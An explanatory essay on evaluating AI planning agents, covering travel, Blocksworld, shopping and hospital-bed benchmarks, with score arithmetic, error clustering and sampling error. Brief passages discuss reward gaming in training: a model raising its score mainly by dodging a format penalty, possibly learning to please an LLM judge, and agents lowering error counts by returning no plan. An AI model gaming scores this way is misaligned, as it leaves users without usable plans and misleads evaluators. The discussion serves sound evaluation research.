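| Whether an agent may book trips without human review | final pass rate over all tasks |
| Which agent writes the most useful drafts | time people need to repair the drafts, and faults they miss |
| What to fix in an agent | pass rate for each check |
| Which of several feasible plans to offer | quality scores or human preferences |
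| How to reward a model during training | graded score with gates |

The final pass rate is the only score here that measures how often the whole plan works, so builders who also publish a composite should print the two together. The pass rate alone doesn't show that unsupervised booking is safe, since the remaining failures might be expensive.

### Using the score to train a model

Partial credit is especially useful in training, because a model that always gets zero has nothing to learn from. *TripScore* tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several plans for the same request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. *TripScore* used eight plans per request. If each plan had an independent 5 percent chance of being feasible, all eight would fail 66 percent of the time. An all-or-nothing reward would then give them all the same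 score, and the model would learn nothing from them.

*TripScore* combines gates with graded quality in one score:

```
format fails:                       score = −3
format passes, commonsense fails:   score = 0
both pass:                          score = 2 + quality + w × preferences
```

A plan fails the format checks if its layout is wrong or if it includes an invented hotel or a wrong departure time. Quality is a weighted average of seven measures between 0 and 1, such as a sensible pace and short distances between stops. The preference score also runs from 0 to 1. For real users' requests, *w* is 1.4, so the highest possible score is 4.4.

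Plan A would get 0 because the museum is closed when the travellers arrive. Plan B would get at least 2 because *TripScore* treats the budget as a preference.

To set the weights, 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts for each pair. A search then found the weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. A sensible pace and short distances received weights of 0.7, and famous landmarks received 0.1. The resulting score agreed with the experts 60.75 percent of the time, compared with 71.69 percent agreement between two experts.

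The experts' judgments set a realistic upper limit for the score, since no formula can fully match people who disagree among themselves. Both plans in every pair had already passed the format and commonsense checks, so the comparison tested only the quality and preference parts. It provides no evidence that −3 and 0 are the right scores for failed plans. The weights are also uncertain, because other settings changed the agreement by less than three percentage points.

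For training, *TripScore* used only the rules and left out the parts that need a language-model judge. This made training faster and reduced the risk that the model would learn to please the judge instead of planning better. Qwen3-8B first learned from 2,094 plans written by GPT-4o that had passed the checks, and then trained with GRPO on synthetic requests. Here are its results on the 219 real requests:

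| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.53 | 2.04 |
| Plans that pass the format checks | 77% | 88% |
| Of those, plans that pass the commonsense checks | 83% | 77% |
| All requests with a plan that passes both | 64% | 68% |
| Average score of plans that pass both | 3.46 | 3.53 |

The last two rows show that the share of usable plans rose less than the increase in the average score suggests. About two thirds of the score's rise came from avoiding the −3 penalty. A plan that fails on commonsense instead of format scores three points more, although the traveller still can't follow it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved on both sets of checks, and its share of usable plans rose from 65 to 71 percent. The fall in Qwen3-8B's commonsense pass rate is therefore not an inevitable result of this reward.

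The 64 percent is also evidence that this model could have learned without graded rewards. If its chances were similar on the training requests, most groups of eight plans would have included both passes and failures, so an all-or-nothing reward would usually have given it some contrast to learn from. Partial credit would matter more for a weaker model, or for requests the model almost never gets right. A builder could test this by training the same model once with each reward and comparing the share of usable plans.

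The experts compared plans by DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, not by the trained models. A model trained on a score may raise it in ways experts wouldn't value, so *TripScore*'s agreement with experts may not hold for the trained models' plans. Experts could compare plans written before and after training, without being told which is which, to show whether the higher scores reflect better plans.

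## Reading the results as evidence about agents

In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo produced feasible plans for 0.6 percent of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests when it had to search for information itself, and 4.4 percent when it was given the relevant records at the start. The model is now several generations old, but Xie and colleagues published enough detail to work out why the scores were low.

When supplied with the records, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6 percent of individual commonsense checks, but only 15.2 percent of its plans passed all eight. Xie and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that agents fail to consider multiple constraints together. A simpler explanation is that each plan must pass eight checks and can fail on any of them.

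### Many chances to fail

Suppose an agent's mistakes are independent, so that failing one check makes it no more or less likely to fail another. The share of plans that pass everything is then the product of the separate pass rates. These are GPT-4-Turbo's rates when it received the records:

| Check | Easy requests | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real entities | 76.4% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Complete plan | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
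| Right city | 89.1% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Sensible route | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| No repeated restaurant | 91.1% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| No repeated attraction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compatible transport | 60.1% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Minimum stay | 37.4% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| **Product of all eight** | **13%** | **8%** | **14%** |

The three products average about 12 percent, slightly below the measured 15.2 percent. The same calculation gives 1.8 percent for the runs with tools, where the measured rate was 2.0 percent. Independent slips therefore account for most of the gap between the micro and macro rates.

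Much of GPT-4-Turbo's shortfall came from violating minimum-stay rules. If it had always respected them and made its other mistakes at the same rates, the average product would have been about 37 percent. A developer could try to reduce these errors by making the minimum-stay field more prominent in the hotel records, without changing how the agent plans.

The calculation doesn't fully refute Xie and colleagues, because it uses pass rates from runs in which the agent had to handle every rule at once. Each rate might have been higher if the agent had faced only that rule. GPT-4-Turbo stayed within budget on 35.1 percent of medium requests, which have one other hard constraint, and on 25.1 percent of hard requests, which have more. The extra constraints probably made the budget harder to meet, but they didn't have this effect on every rule, since the pass rates for room type and house rules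 were higher on hard requests.

When GPT-4-Turbo had to use tools, missing information added to these problems. For a seven-day trip, it saved an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notebook, while the reference plans needed 4.0. Its pass rate fell to 31–37 percent for real entities and 53–58 percent for complete plans.

### When failures cluster

DeepPlanning's published scores allow a rougher version of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues give an average commonsense score over eight dimensions and the share of plans that meet all the user's requirements. If failures were independent and equally common in every dimension, the share of fully correct travel plans would be:

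```
estimate = (commonsense score)^8 × (share meeting user requirements)

GPT-5.2, high effort:  0.885^8 × 0.833 = 0.31
```

The last column below gives the average commonsense score of the plans that failed. It can be calculated from the published averages because every fully correct plan scores 100 percent.

| Agent | Estimate | Measured | Commonsense score of failed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 31% | 35.0% | 82% |
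| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 18.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 11% | 22.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 24% | 61.5% | 64% |

GPT-5.2's result is close to the estimate, but both Claude models produced far more correct plans than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes cluster, so many plans have none and the rest have several. Claude Opus 4.6 gets many more plans fully right than GPT-5.2 but has a lower composite score (83.2 against 85.8) because its incorrect plans fail more checks.

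Mistakes can cluster for reasons that have little to do with how the agent plans. An agent that returns no plan fails every check, and a single invented hotel can cause several failures. The benchmark also combines tasks of different difficulty, and Chinese tasks with English ones. Suppose an agent passes each of nine checks 99 percent of the time on half the tasks and 60 percent of the time on the other half, and its mistakes are independent within each half. Its average pass rate is 79.5 percent. If mistakes were independent across all tasks, that average would mean about 13 percent of plans pass all nine checks, but this agent would get 46 percent fully right. Its mistakes cluster in the overall results because its pass rate differs between the two halves.

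Separate results for each language and trip length would show how much of the clustering comes from mixing tasks. In an earlier comparison by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in English than in Chinese, so language is worth checking first for the Opus models.

A close match between the estimate and the result doesn't prove that the checks are independent either, because opposite effects can cancel. Choosing the cheapest hotel might help a plan meet the budget but make it more likely to violate a minimum-stay rule, while a missing hotel fails several checks together. Using the average pass rate also ignores differences between checks. For TravelPlanner, raising the average of 80.6 percent to the eighth power gives 18 percent, but multiplying the separate rates gives 12 percent. DeepPlanning's estimates are therefore probably too high, and its failures more clustered than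 the table suggests.

### Why progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing scores also affect how improvement looks over time. If a plan faces nine independent checks with equal pass rates, steady progress on each check produces uneven progress in the final score:

| Pass rate on each check | Plans that pass all nine |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger language models because the scoring gives no credit until every part of an answer is right. With a score that gives partial credit, performance improves smoothly with model size.

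The scoring arithmetic explains only part of the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, however. The commonsense score rose from 79.3 to 86.1 percent, and the share of plans meeting all the user's requirements rose from 70.9 to 80.3 percent. If mistakes had been independent, those gains would have raised the final result from 11 to 24 percent, but it actually rose from 22.7 to 61.5 percent. The newer model made fewer mistakes and also concentrated them in fewer plans, which a user would notice.

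### Simple programs, checkers and solvers

Xie and colleagues also tested a greedy search, a program that looked for low-cost options without a language model. On the test set, 31.8 percent of its plans met all the hard constraints, compared with 23.1 percent of GPT-4-Turbo's. Every request includes a budget, so a program that minimises cost has an advantage on this score.

None of the greedy plans for the 1,000 requests passed all the commonsense checks, which suggests that the program broke the same rule, or the same few rules, every time. A programmer might have fixed that with a few more lines of code, so the program's final score of zero isn't the best a simple method could do. But the comparison shows that an agent can do well on hard constraints without understanding much about travel.

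Other researchers have added programs to the agent itself. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose a plan and ran a set of checkers on it. If a checker found a fault, the model received a description of the fault and tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate rose from 4.4 to 20.6 percent.

The checkers in this system test the same things as those in the benchmark. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with newer models, reports using the benchmark's own evaluation code as the checkers. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.3 to 23.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4 to 25.0 percent. Unlike an agent working alone, these agents could find out which rules they had broken before submitting a final answer.

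The runs with feedback also had more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of passing, ten attempts would produce at least one passing plan for 36 percent of requests without any feedback. The real figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others. Still, the 20.6 percent pass rate doesn't show how much the feedback helped. A fairer comparison would give the model ten varied attempts in both conditions and describe the faults in only one of them.

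A solver can take over the search for a plan completely. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model turned each request into a list of steps and then into code that stated the constraints. The Z3 solver then searched for a plan that satisfied them. Given enough time and a correct translation, Z3 finds a plan whenever one exists.

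The table compares results on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, a smaller set than the test set. Hao and colleagues cite the 65 percent result for Gundawar and colleagues' method.

| System | Feasible plans |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo alone, with records supplied | 4.4% |
| o1-preview alone, with records supplied | 10.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with checkers' feedback | 20.6% |
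| o1-preview with checkers' feedback | 65% |
| GPT-4 with a solver | 93.3% |

Adding a solver to GPT-4 made far more difference than replacing GPT-4-Turbo with o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model. But the solver system also depended on three detailed examples and matching code that Hao and colleagues wrote, which covered almost every step needed to express TravelPlanner's constraints. The language model had to adapt this material to new requests but did not have to discover the rules itself.

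The results still depended on the model. On the test set, the system solved 93.9 percent of requests with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2 percent with GPT-4 and 67.8 percent with Mistral Large. The solver was the same, so the differences come from how well each model translated the requests into working code. When the Mistral system delivered a plan, it was correct 97.0 percent of the time. It usually failed by returning no plan, which is easier for a user to notice than a faulty itinerary.

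Hao and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword all the prompts and examples for every validation request. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 93.3 to 86.7 percent, so the exact wording wasn't essential. TravelPlanner's short list of constraint types probably helped more, since Shao and colleagues' solver-based planner did much worse on ChinaTravel's more varied requests.

The solver also helped with impossible requests, because it could identify which constraints conflicted. On 39 such requests, with simulated users who refused to change certain things, the system found an acceptable change and a working plan in 78.6 percent of cases on average. Without the solver it succeeded in 25.2 percent, but that version had only one round of suggestions instead of up to ten, so the solver may not account for the whole difference.

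Whether these scores are fair depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A company that plans to sell an AI travel agent that includes a solver should test the whole system. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model can plan should test the model alone, then with the checkers or solver, and publish both results.

### Reasoning effort and tool limits

The name of a model doesn't fully describe the agent that a benchmark tested. DeepPlanning's leaderboard includes several models with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering:

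| Model | Fully correct travel plans, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26.3% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.2 would rank near the bottom or near the top of the leaderboard depending on whether extended reasoning is turned on. Qwen3.5-Plus did about equally well either way, so extended reasoning doesn't help every model on these tasks.

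Limits on tool calls also matter. DeepPlanning allows 400 calls per travel task, of which GPT-5.2 used about 224 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 73. TREK's limit of 15 counted calls leaves an agent much less room to check and correct its plan.

Zhang and colleagues found that models making more tool calls generally scored higher. In TREK, Qi and colleagues found no such link between effort and accuracy. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, while Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 and got 2.6 percent of solvable tasks right. Both findings come from comparing different models, so neither shows whether a given agent would improve if it were allowed to do more. A benchmark builder could test that by running one agent with limits of 15, 30 and 60 tool calls.

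A newer model may do little better than an older one if neither can look anything up. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was only marginally better than GPT-4o on a few of TravelEval's measures. They also found that the tool-using agent Claude Code did better than the plain model on accuracy and cost but slightly worse on the other dimensions.

### Sampling error

Every pass rate would change somewhat with a different set of tasks. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is:

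```
p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

GPT-5.6 solved 46.2 percent of TREK's 533 solvable tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 41.9 to 50.4 percent. The interval for the next-best agent, Kimi-K2.5, is 13.9 to 20.3 percent, so GPT-5.6's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

The order is much less certain lower in the ranking. GLM-5 solved 13.1 percent of the tasks and Gemma-4-31B solved 12.0 percent, or about 70 tasks against 64. Since both agents attempted the same tasks, the best comparison uses only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. Suppose both agents solved 50 of the same tasks, leaving 20 that only GLM-5 solved and 14 that only Gemma solved. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39 percent of the time.

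The confidence interval formula fails when an agent solves no tasks. Qi and colleagues report an interval of 0.0 to 0.0 percent for Nova-Pro, but an agent with a true pass rate of 0.5 percent could also fail all 533 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule for samples with no successes, Nova-Pro's true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent.

Very low scores also make it hard to compare methods. Xie and colleagues tried four ways of prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo with the records supplied, and the final pass rates on the test set ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, or four to seven plans. None of the methods came close to solving the benchmark, and the differences are too small to show which was best.

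### Repeated runs

The same agent can also give different answers to the same task. When Gundawar and colleagues repeated the GPT-4-Turbo baseline on TravelPlanner's validation set, 25.6 percent of the plans (about 46) passed all the commonsense checks, compared with 17.2 percent (about 31) in the original experiment. The final pass rate was 4.4 percent both times.

The difference may not be due to chance alone. The paper's results refer to GPT-4-Turbo, but its list of resources names gpt-4-0613, an earlier version of GPT-4. Researchers should record the exact model version and the date of the run, because a provider can change which model a name refers to.

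TREK's results come from one run per agent. Qi and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, but they note that hosted models can still vary, and they advise readers to treat differences of one or two tasks as ties. DeepPlanning averages four runs, which reduces this variation, but the extra runs don't add new tasks, so its results are still evidence about only 120 trips, each attempted in two languages.

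An average over runs also hides how reliable the agent is. GPT-5.2's 35.0 percent could mean it always solved the same 35 percent of tasks, or it had a 35 percent chance on every task. In the second case, it would solve 1.5 percent of tasks in all four runs and 82 percent in at least one. A traveller who gets a single plan needs consistent results, while a company that can check several plans and keep the best one benefits from variety. Publishing both the share of tasks solved in every run and the share solved in at least one would help both the traveller and the company.

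### What the error counts can show

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 of them travel plans. They sorted the errors into three groups: failures to find or use information, failures on individual requirements, and failures to make the whole plan fit together. The third group was the largest, with 101 errors in the travel plans. Breaches of unstated constraints, part of the second group, accounted for another 86.

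Both counts are higher than the number of plans, so some plans must have had more than one error of the same kind. The totals don't show how many plans had at least one. They also don't show what caused the errors. For example, an agent that forgets to look up a journey time may then schedule two activities that overlap, and an annotator could record both a missing search and a faulty schedule, although one lookup would have prevented both. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the missing fact and checking whether the schedule improves.

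TREK counts tasks instead of errors, so a plan with three badly timed journeys counts once. These are the percentages of applicable tasks that failed each check:

| Check | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nova-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers' implied needs | 53.7% | 73.1% | 77.3% | 89.6% |
| Travel times | 13.3% | 50.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Requested items and complete plan | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
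| Every city included, on multi-city trips | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 37.9% |
| Opening hours | 5.4% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 59.5% |
| Budget | 5.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 27.0% |
| No invented entries | 5.1% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 27.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well as Kimi-K2.5, or slightly better, on most checks. But it failed the travel-time check much more often, which helps explain why it solved 4.9 percent of the solvable tasks while Kimi solved 17.1 percent. Nova-Pro did poorly on almost every check, so fixing only its schedules would achieve little.

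The table gives only a range for how much an agent would gain from fixing one weakness. If GPT-5.6 met every implied need, it would solve between 46.2 percent of tasks, its current score, and about 86 percent, the share of its plans with workable opening hours and travel times. The exact gain depends on how many of its plans failed only the check for implied needs, which benchmark builders can count from the results for individual tasks.

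Raw error counts are even harder to compare between agents. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark of trips for several people, found that missing local transport was by far the most common fault in the plans of four models. An itinerary may need a dozen local journeys but only one or two hotels, so part of the difference comes from the number of chances to make each mistake. Dividing each error count by the number of journeys or hotels would better show which task the agents find harder.

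Agents can also reduce their error counts by failing to produce plans. In GroupTravelBench, between 13 and 27 percent of runs by Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max ended because the agent kept repeating tool calls. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests, and one returns 100 plans with 200 errors while the other returns 75 plans with 180 errors. The second agent makes fewer errors in total but more per plan (2.4 against 2.0), and it leaves 25 users without a plan.

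### Which benchmarks still separate strong agents

TravelPlanner is no longer very useful for comparing systems that include a solver. Hao and colleagues' system, using GPT-4 and an extra step that first summarised each request in a fixed format, reached 97.0 percent on the test set. The benchmark may still distinguish between language models working alone, but o1-preview's score of 10.0 percent dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

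The March 2026 update of Zhang and colleagues' DeepPlanning leaderboard clearly separated the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5 percent of travel plans fully right, followed by GPT-5.2 with 35.0 percent and Qwen3.5-Plus with 26.3 percent. Even if we count only 120 independent tasks, sampling error is at most about nine percentage points either way for each score, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

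The final score is less informative at the bottom of the leaderboard. Eight of the 22 entries got fewer than 1 percent of travel plans fully right, although their commonsense scores ranged from 36.7 to 58.4 percent.

The March update also corrected some answers in DeepPlanning's shopping tasks. The share of carts that DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning filled correctly rose from 10.6 percent in the January results to 38.0 percent on the new version. New runs may account for some of that increase, but scores from the two versions shouldn't appear in the same ranking. The travel scores didn't change.

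The best score on TREK, also from 2026, is 46.2 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But GPT-5.6 was the only tested model that Qi and colleagues describe as a closed frontier model. They couldn't test Claude because its provider blocks access from their location. The results show a large gap between GPT-5.6 and the other 14 agents, but they don't show whether TREK would separate GPT-5.6 from its closest competitors. Much of the remaining difficulty also comes from the disputed lists of implied needs.

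Neither leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests planning agents on phone tasks, reports overall scores of 76.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 75.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's lead depends on one of the four categories, the use of prepared skills, where it scored 93.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.0 percent. If that category were removed and the other three kept their relative weights, Claude Opus 5 would lead by about one point.

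That result doesn't predict how well the newer models would plan travel. Claude's jump from 22.7 to 61.5 percent on DeepPlanning between two consecutive versions is better evidence that the March 2026 scores are out of date. If the best agents are now close to the maximum score, builders could keep the benchmark useful for longer by adding more long trips. Zhang and colleagues found that composite scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, so longer trips may still distinguish between agents that plan short ones equally well.

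## Applying the design outside travel

Many disputes over travel benchmarks concern rules that their builders had to choose, such as how long a museum visit should last or which facilities suit a guest with a dog. Builders in other domains may have fewer such choices. Block puzzles have a complete set of written rules, and online shopping has exact prices. Deliveries and hospital wards have physical limits that a program can at least partly describe.

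### Replaying a plan one action at a time

Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table with one hand, which can hold one block at a time. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists four actions, each with preconditions and effects: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. For example, a planner can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds the block, which is no longer on the table.

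VAL, the tool that Howey, Long and Fox built for planning competitions, replays a plan from the starting position:

```
state = the starting facts
for each action in the plan:
    if any precondition is missing from state:  fail
    remove the facts that the action makes false
    add the facts that the action makes true
pass if state contains every goal fact
```

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to put the blue block on the yellow one, and an agent submits a plan of three actions.

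| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | red is on blue, nothing is on red, the hand is empty | legal, and the hand now holds red |
| Pick up blue | blue is on the table, nothing is on blue, the hand is empty | illegal, because the hand still holds red |
| Stack blue on yellow | the hand holds blue, nothing is on yellow | not reached |

The plan fails at its second action, but it would pass if the agent first put down the red block. VAL, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses to check plans in five domains, reports the first failing action and its unmet preconditions. An exceeded travel budget is harder to trace because the mistake may not be any single purchase.

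*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that applies this approach to 600 Blocksworld puzzles and 285 delivery problems. The paper tests two language models on the puzzles. Templates turn each formal problem into English, and the model writes one action per line. A program converts the lines back into formal actions for the validator. An answer counts as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it, so parsing errors can still affect the score.

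Blocksworld needs no commonsense checks because the model is given every rule in the preconditions. Valmeekam and colleagues replace the names of blocks and actions with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program treats the renamed puzzle as identical to the original, so a drop in a language model's score shows how much it relied on familiar names. Renaming the items in a travel task would prevent the model from using the commonsense knowledge that the task is meant to test.

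This exactness makes the test less realistic, because the agent never has to search for a fact, interpret a vague wish or recover from an action that didn't work. VAL would also accept a plan that lifts and replaces the same block a hundred times before solving the puzzle. A high score is good evidence that a model can track the effects of its actions, but weak evidence that it would look up a museum's closing time without being told to.

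### Feasible and optimal plans

*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from DeepPlanning's) defines a plan as feasible if every action is legal and the last one reaches the goal. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan is shorter. In the three-block puzzle, the corrected plan has four actions and is optimal. A plan that first moves the red block onto the yellow one and then to the table is also feasible, but it needs six actions, so it is not optimal.

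PlanBench has separate planning tests for whether a plan is valid and whether it has the lowest cost. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 solved a puzzle in six actions, two more than the reference plan, because it took apart a stack it could have left alone. Its plan passed the validity test but would have failed the lowest-cost test.

A validator can check feasibility by replaying the plan once. To establish that a plan is optimal, a program also has to show that nothing cheaper exists, which can take far longer. In *GenePlan* (2026), a well-known planning program failed to find an optimal plan within 30 minutes in many domains. *GenePlan* therefore uses a graded score from planning competitions:

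```
quality = cost of the best plan found by any method / cost of this plan
          (0 if the method found no valid plan)
```

If every action counts equally, the six-action plan scores 4/6, or 0.67. Only plans that work get partial credit, so this score avoids giving credit to a nearly perfect trip that nobody can book.

*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* gives both rates for Blocksworld. The runs with help used English descriptions of the rules and up to five rounds of feedback on errors.

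| Model | Feasible plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 with help | 94.7% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with help | 100.0% | 97.2% |

The gap between Claude's two rates grew from 18 to 32 percentage points with feedback, probably because feedback about illegal moves does little to help a model shorten a legal plan. Elsewhere, the same paper reports lower success rates for Claude, 54.8 percent alone and 83.5 percent with feedback, so the exact rates are uncertain.

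### What current models can solve

These models are now old, and the original PlanBench result for GPT-4, 34.3 percent valid plans in Blocksworld, is even older. In more recent tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash working alone scored between 96.8 and 99.2 percent on four sets of PlanBench problems, including two disguised ones, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3 and 49.3 percent.

GPT-5-mini, not VAL, judged the plans in these tests. Gemini's scores are so high that wrong rejections can't have lowered them much, but GPT-5-mini may have rejected some of GPT-5.4's valid plans. Running VAL on the saved answers would show how many.

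PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks, and none needs more than 16 actions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, including puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, gave each model one attempt without tools, and checked every plan with VAL.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The best of three conventional planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 solved none. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 dropped to 152.

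Gemini's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Without the sandwich-making domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 tasks to 201. Conventional planners also keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal, according to Corrêa and colleagues. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal, a method that always works but can waste moves.

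### When the dearer cart costs less

Zhang and colleagues' DeepPlanning includes 120 shopping tasks in which the agent has 15 tools and a small invented catalogue, and must find the cart with the lowest final price. The agent also has to look up details the shopper left out, such as a clothing size.

Coupons make the cheapest cart hard to find. One printed example has a coupon for 200 yuan off every 1,200 yuan spent across all brands. Suppose a shopper with one such coupon wants a jacket and a pair of running shoes that costs 700 yuan, and two jackets meet the request.

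| | With the 450-yuan jacket | With the 520-yuan jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the coupon | 1,150 yuan | 1,220 yuan |
| Discount | none | 200 yuan |
| Final price | 1,150 yuan | **1,020 yuan** |

An agent that picks the cheapest version of each item would pay 130 yuan too much, because the right jacket depends on the rest of the cart.

Zhang and colleagues report the match score, which is the share of the correct products that the agent found, and the share of carts that are exactly right. The cart with the cheaper jacket would have a match score of 50 percent but would not count as exactly right.

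GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort found 84.8 percent of the products but got 54.2 percent of the carts right. Gemini 3 Flash is second in the results table at 51.7 percent, but the paper's text reports 60.0 percent, which would put it first.

The printed sample cart has six products. If that number is typical and GPT-5.2 made its mistakes independently, about 37 percent of its carts would have been right. Its mistakes therefore probably cluster, which would happen if one wrong decision about a coupon changed several products.

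### Whether one correct cart is fair

When only one cart has the lowest price, exact matching is a fair test of whether the agent followed the instruction to find it. But this tests optimality, whereas DeepPlanning's travel tasks test only feasibility. The benchmark's overall ranking averages the shares of correct carts and correct itineraries, so it combines a measure of optimality with a measure of feasibility.

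The guarantee also depends on clear rules. Under DeepPlanning's instructions, the agent deducts a same-brand coupon's "discounted amount" from the cart's total before it tests a coupon that covers all brands. One printed example has a 1,300-yuan cart, with 1,000 yuan spent on one brand, and a same-brand coupon for 60 yuan off every 400. The phrase has two possible meanings:

- If it means the 60 yuan saved, 1,240 yuan remains, and the shopper can use both coupons.
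- If it means the 400 yuan of goods that earned the discount, 900 yuan remains, and the shopper can't combine them.

The printed solution uses only the larger coupon, which fits the second meaning. An agent can find out which meaning the tool uses by trying to add both coupons, because the tool checks whether each one applies. But a builder who calculated the best carts under one meaning and programmed the tool with the other would store wrong answers. DeepPlanning's March 2026 update corrected some of the shopping answers, though the corrections may be unrelated to coupons.

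Exact matching also gives the same score to very different mistakes. A cart with the cheaper jacket would still serve the shopper well, though it would cost 130 yuan more, but it gets the same 50 percent match score as a cart with the right jacket and shoes in the wrong size. The published scores compare only products, so an agent that chose the right ones but forgot the coupon would presumably get full marks.

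A rule-based checker could separate these cases. It would first test whether the cart meets the request and the budget, then divide the lowest possible price by the price of the agent's cart. The cart with the cheaper jacket would score 1,020/1,150, or 0.89. The builder would still have to calculate the lowest price, but wouldn't have to alter the catalogue to remove one of two equally cheap carts, because the checker could accept both.

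### Deliveries and hospital beds

Planning errors can do more damage when a plan moves goods or patients than when it arranges a trip. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* covers five domains, with ten tasks in each. One domain involves deliveries by truck and aeroplane, and another involves assigning hospital patients to suitable wards while respecting isolation requirements. The shortest possible plans range from 2 to 63 actions, but length is a poor guide to difficulty because some long plans repeat a simple pattern.

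A builder could write a rule for hospital beds in the same form as a Blocksworld action:

```
ACTION: move a patient to a bed
preconditions:  the bed is free
                the ward can treat the patient's condition
                the room is single, if the patient needs isolation
effects:        the patient is in the new bed
                the old bed, if there was one, is free
```

Replaying the plan matters here because a dangerous step may not show in the final arrangement. Suppose a plan moves an infectious patient into a shared room until another patient leaves a single room. A checker that looked only at the final list of beds would approve the plan, but VAL would reject it at the move into the shared room.

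The benchmark by Corrêa and colleagues provides results for several domains of this kind, each with 45 tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver packages with several vehicles | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 44 | 38 | 31 |
| Carry passengers by lift | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Coordinate planetary rovers | 16 | 14 | 34 |

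Gemini did best on sandwiches, where the plans repeat similar actions, and worst on rovers, which have to navigate, collect samples, take images and send data. A company considering a model for deliveries would therefore learn more from the result on the delivery task than from the total of 245.

These tests leave out deadlines and quantities, which Corrêa and colleagues describe as an open challenge, so a delivery plan could pass even if the food would spoil on the way. VAL also can't check a rule that nobody wrote down. If a hospital's formal description omitted staffing, a plan that filled a ward with no nurse on duty would pass. Builders can reduce this risk by asking nurses or dispatchers to review a sample of the plans that pass and turning their objections into new preconditions.

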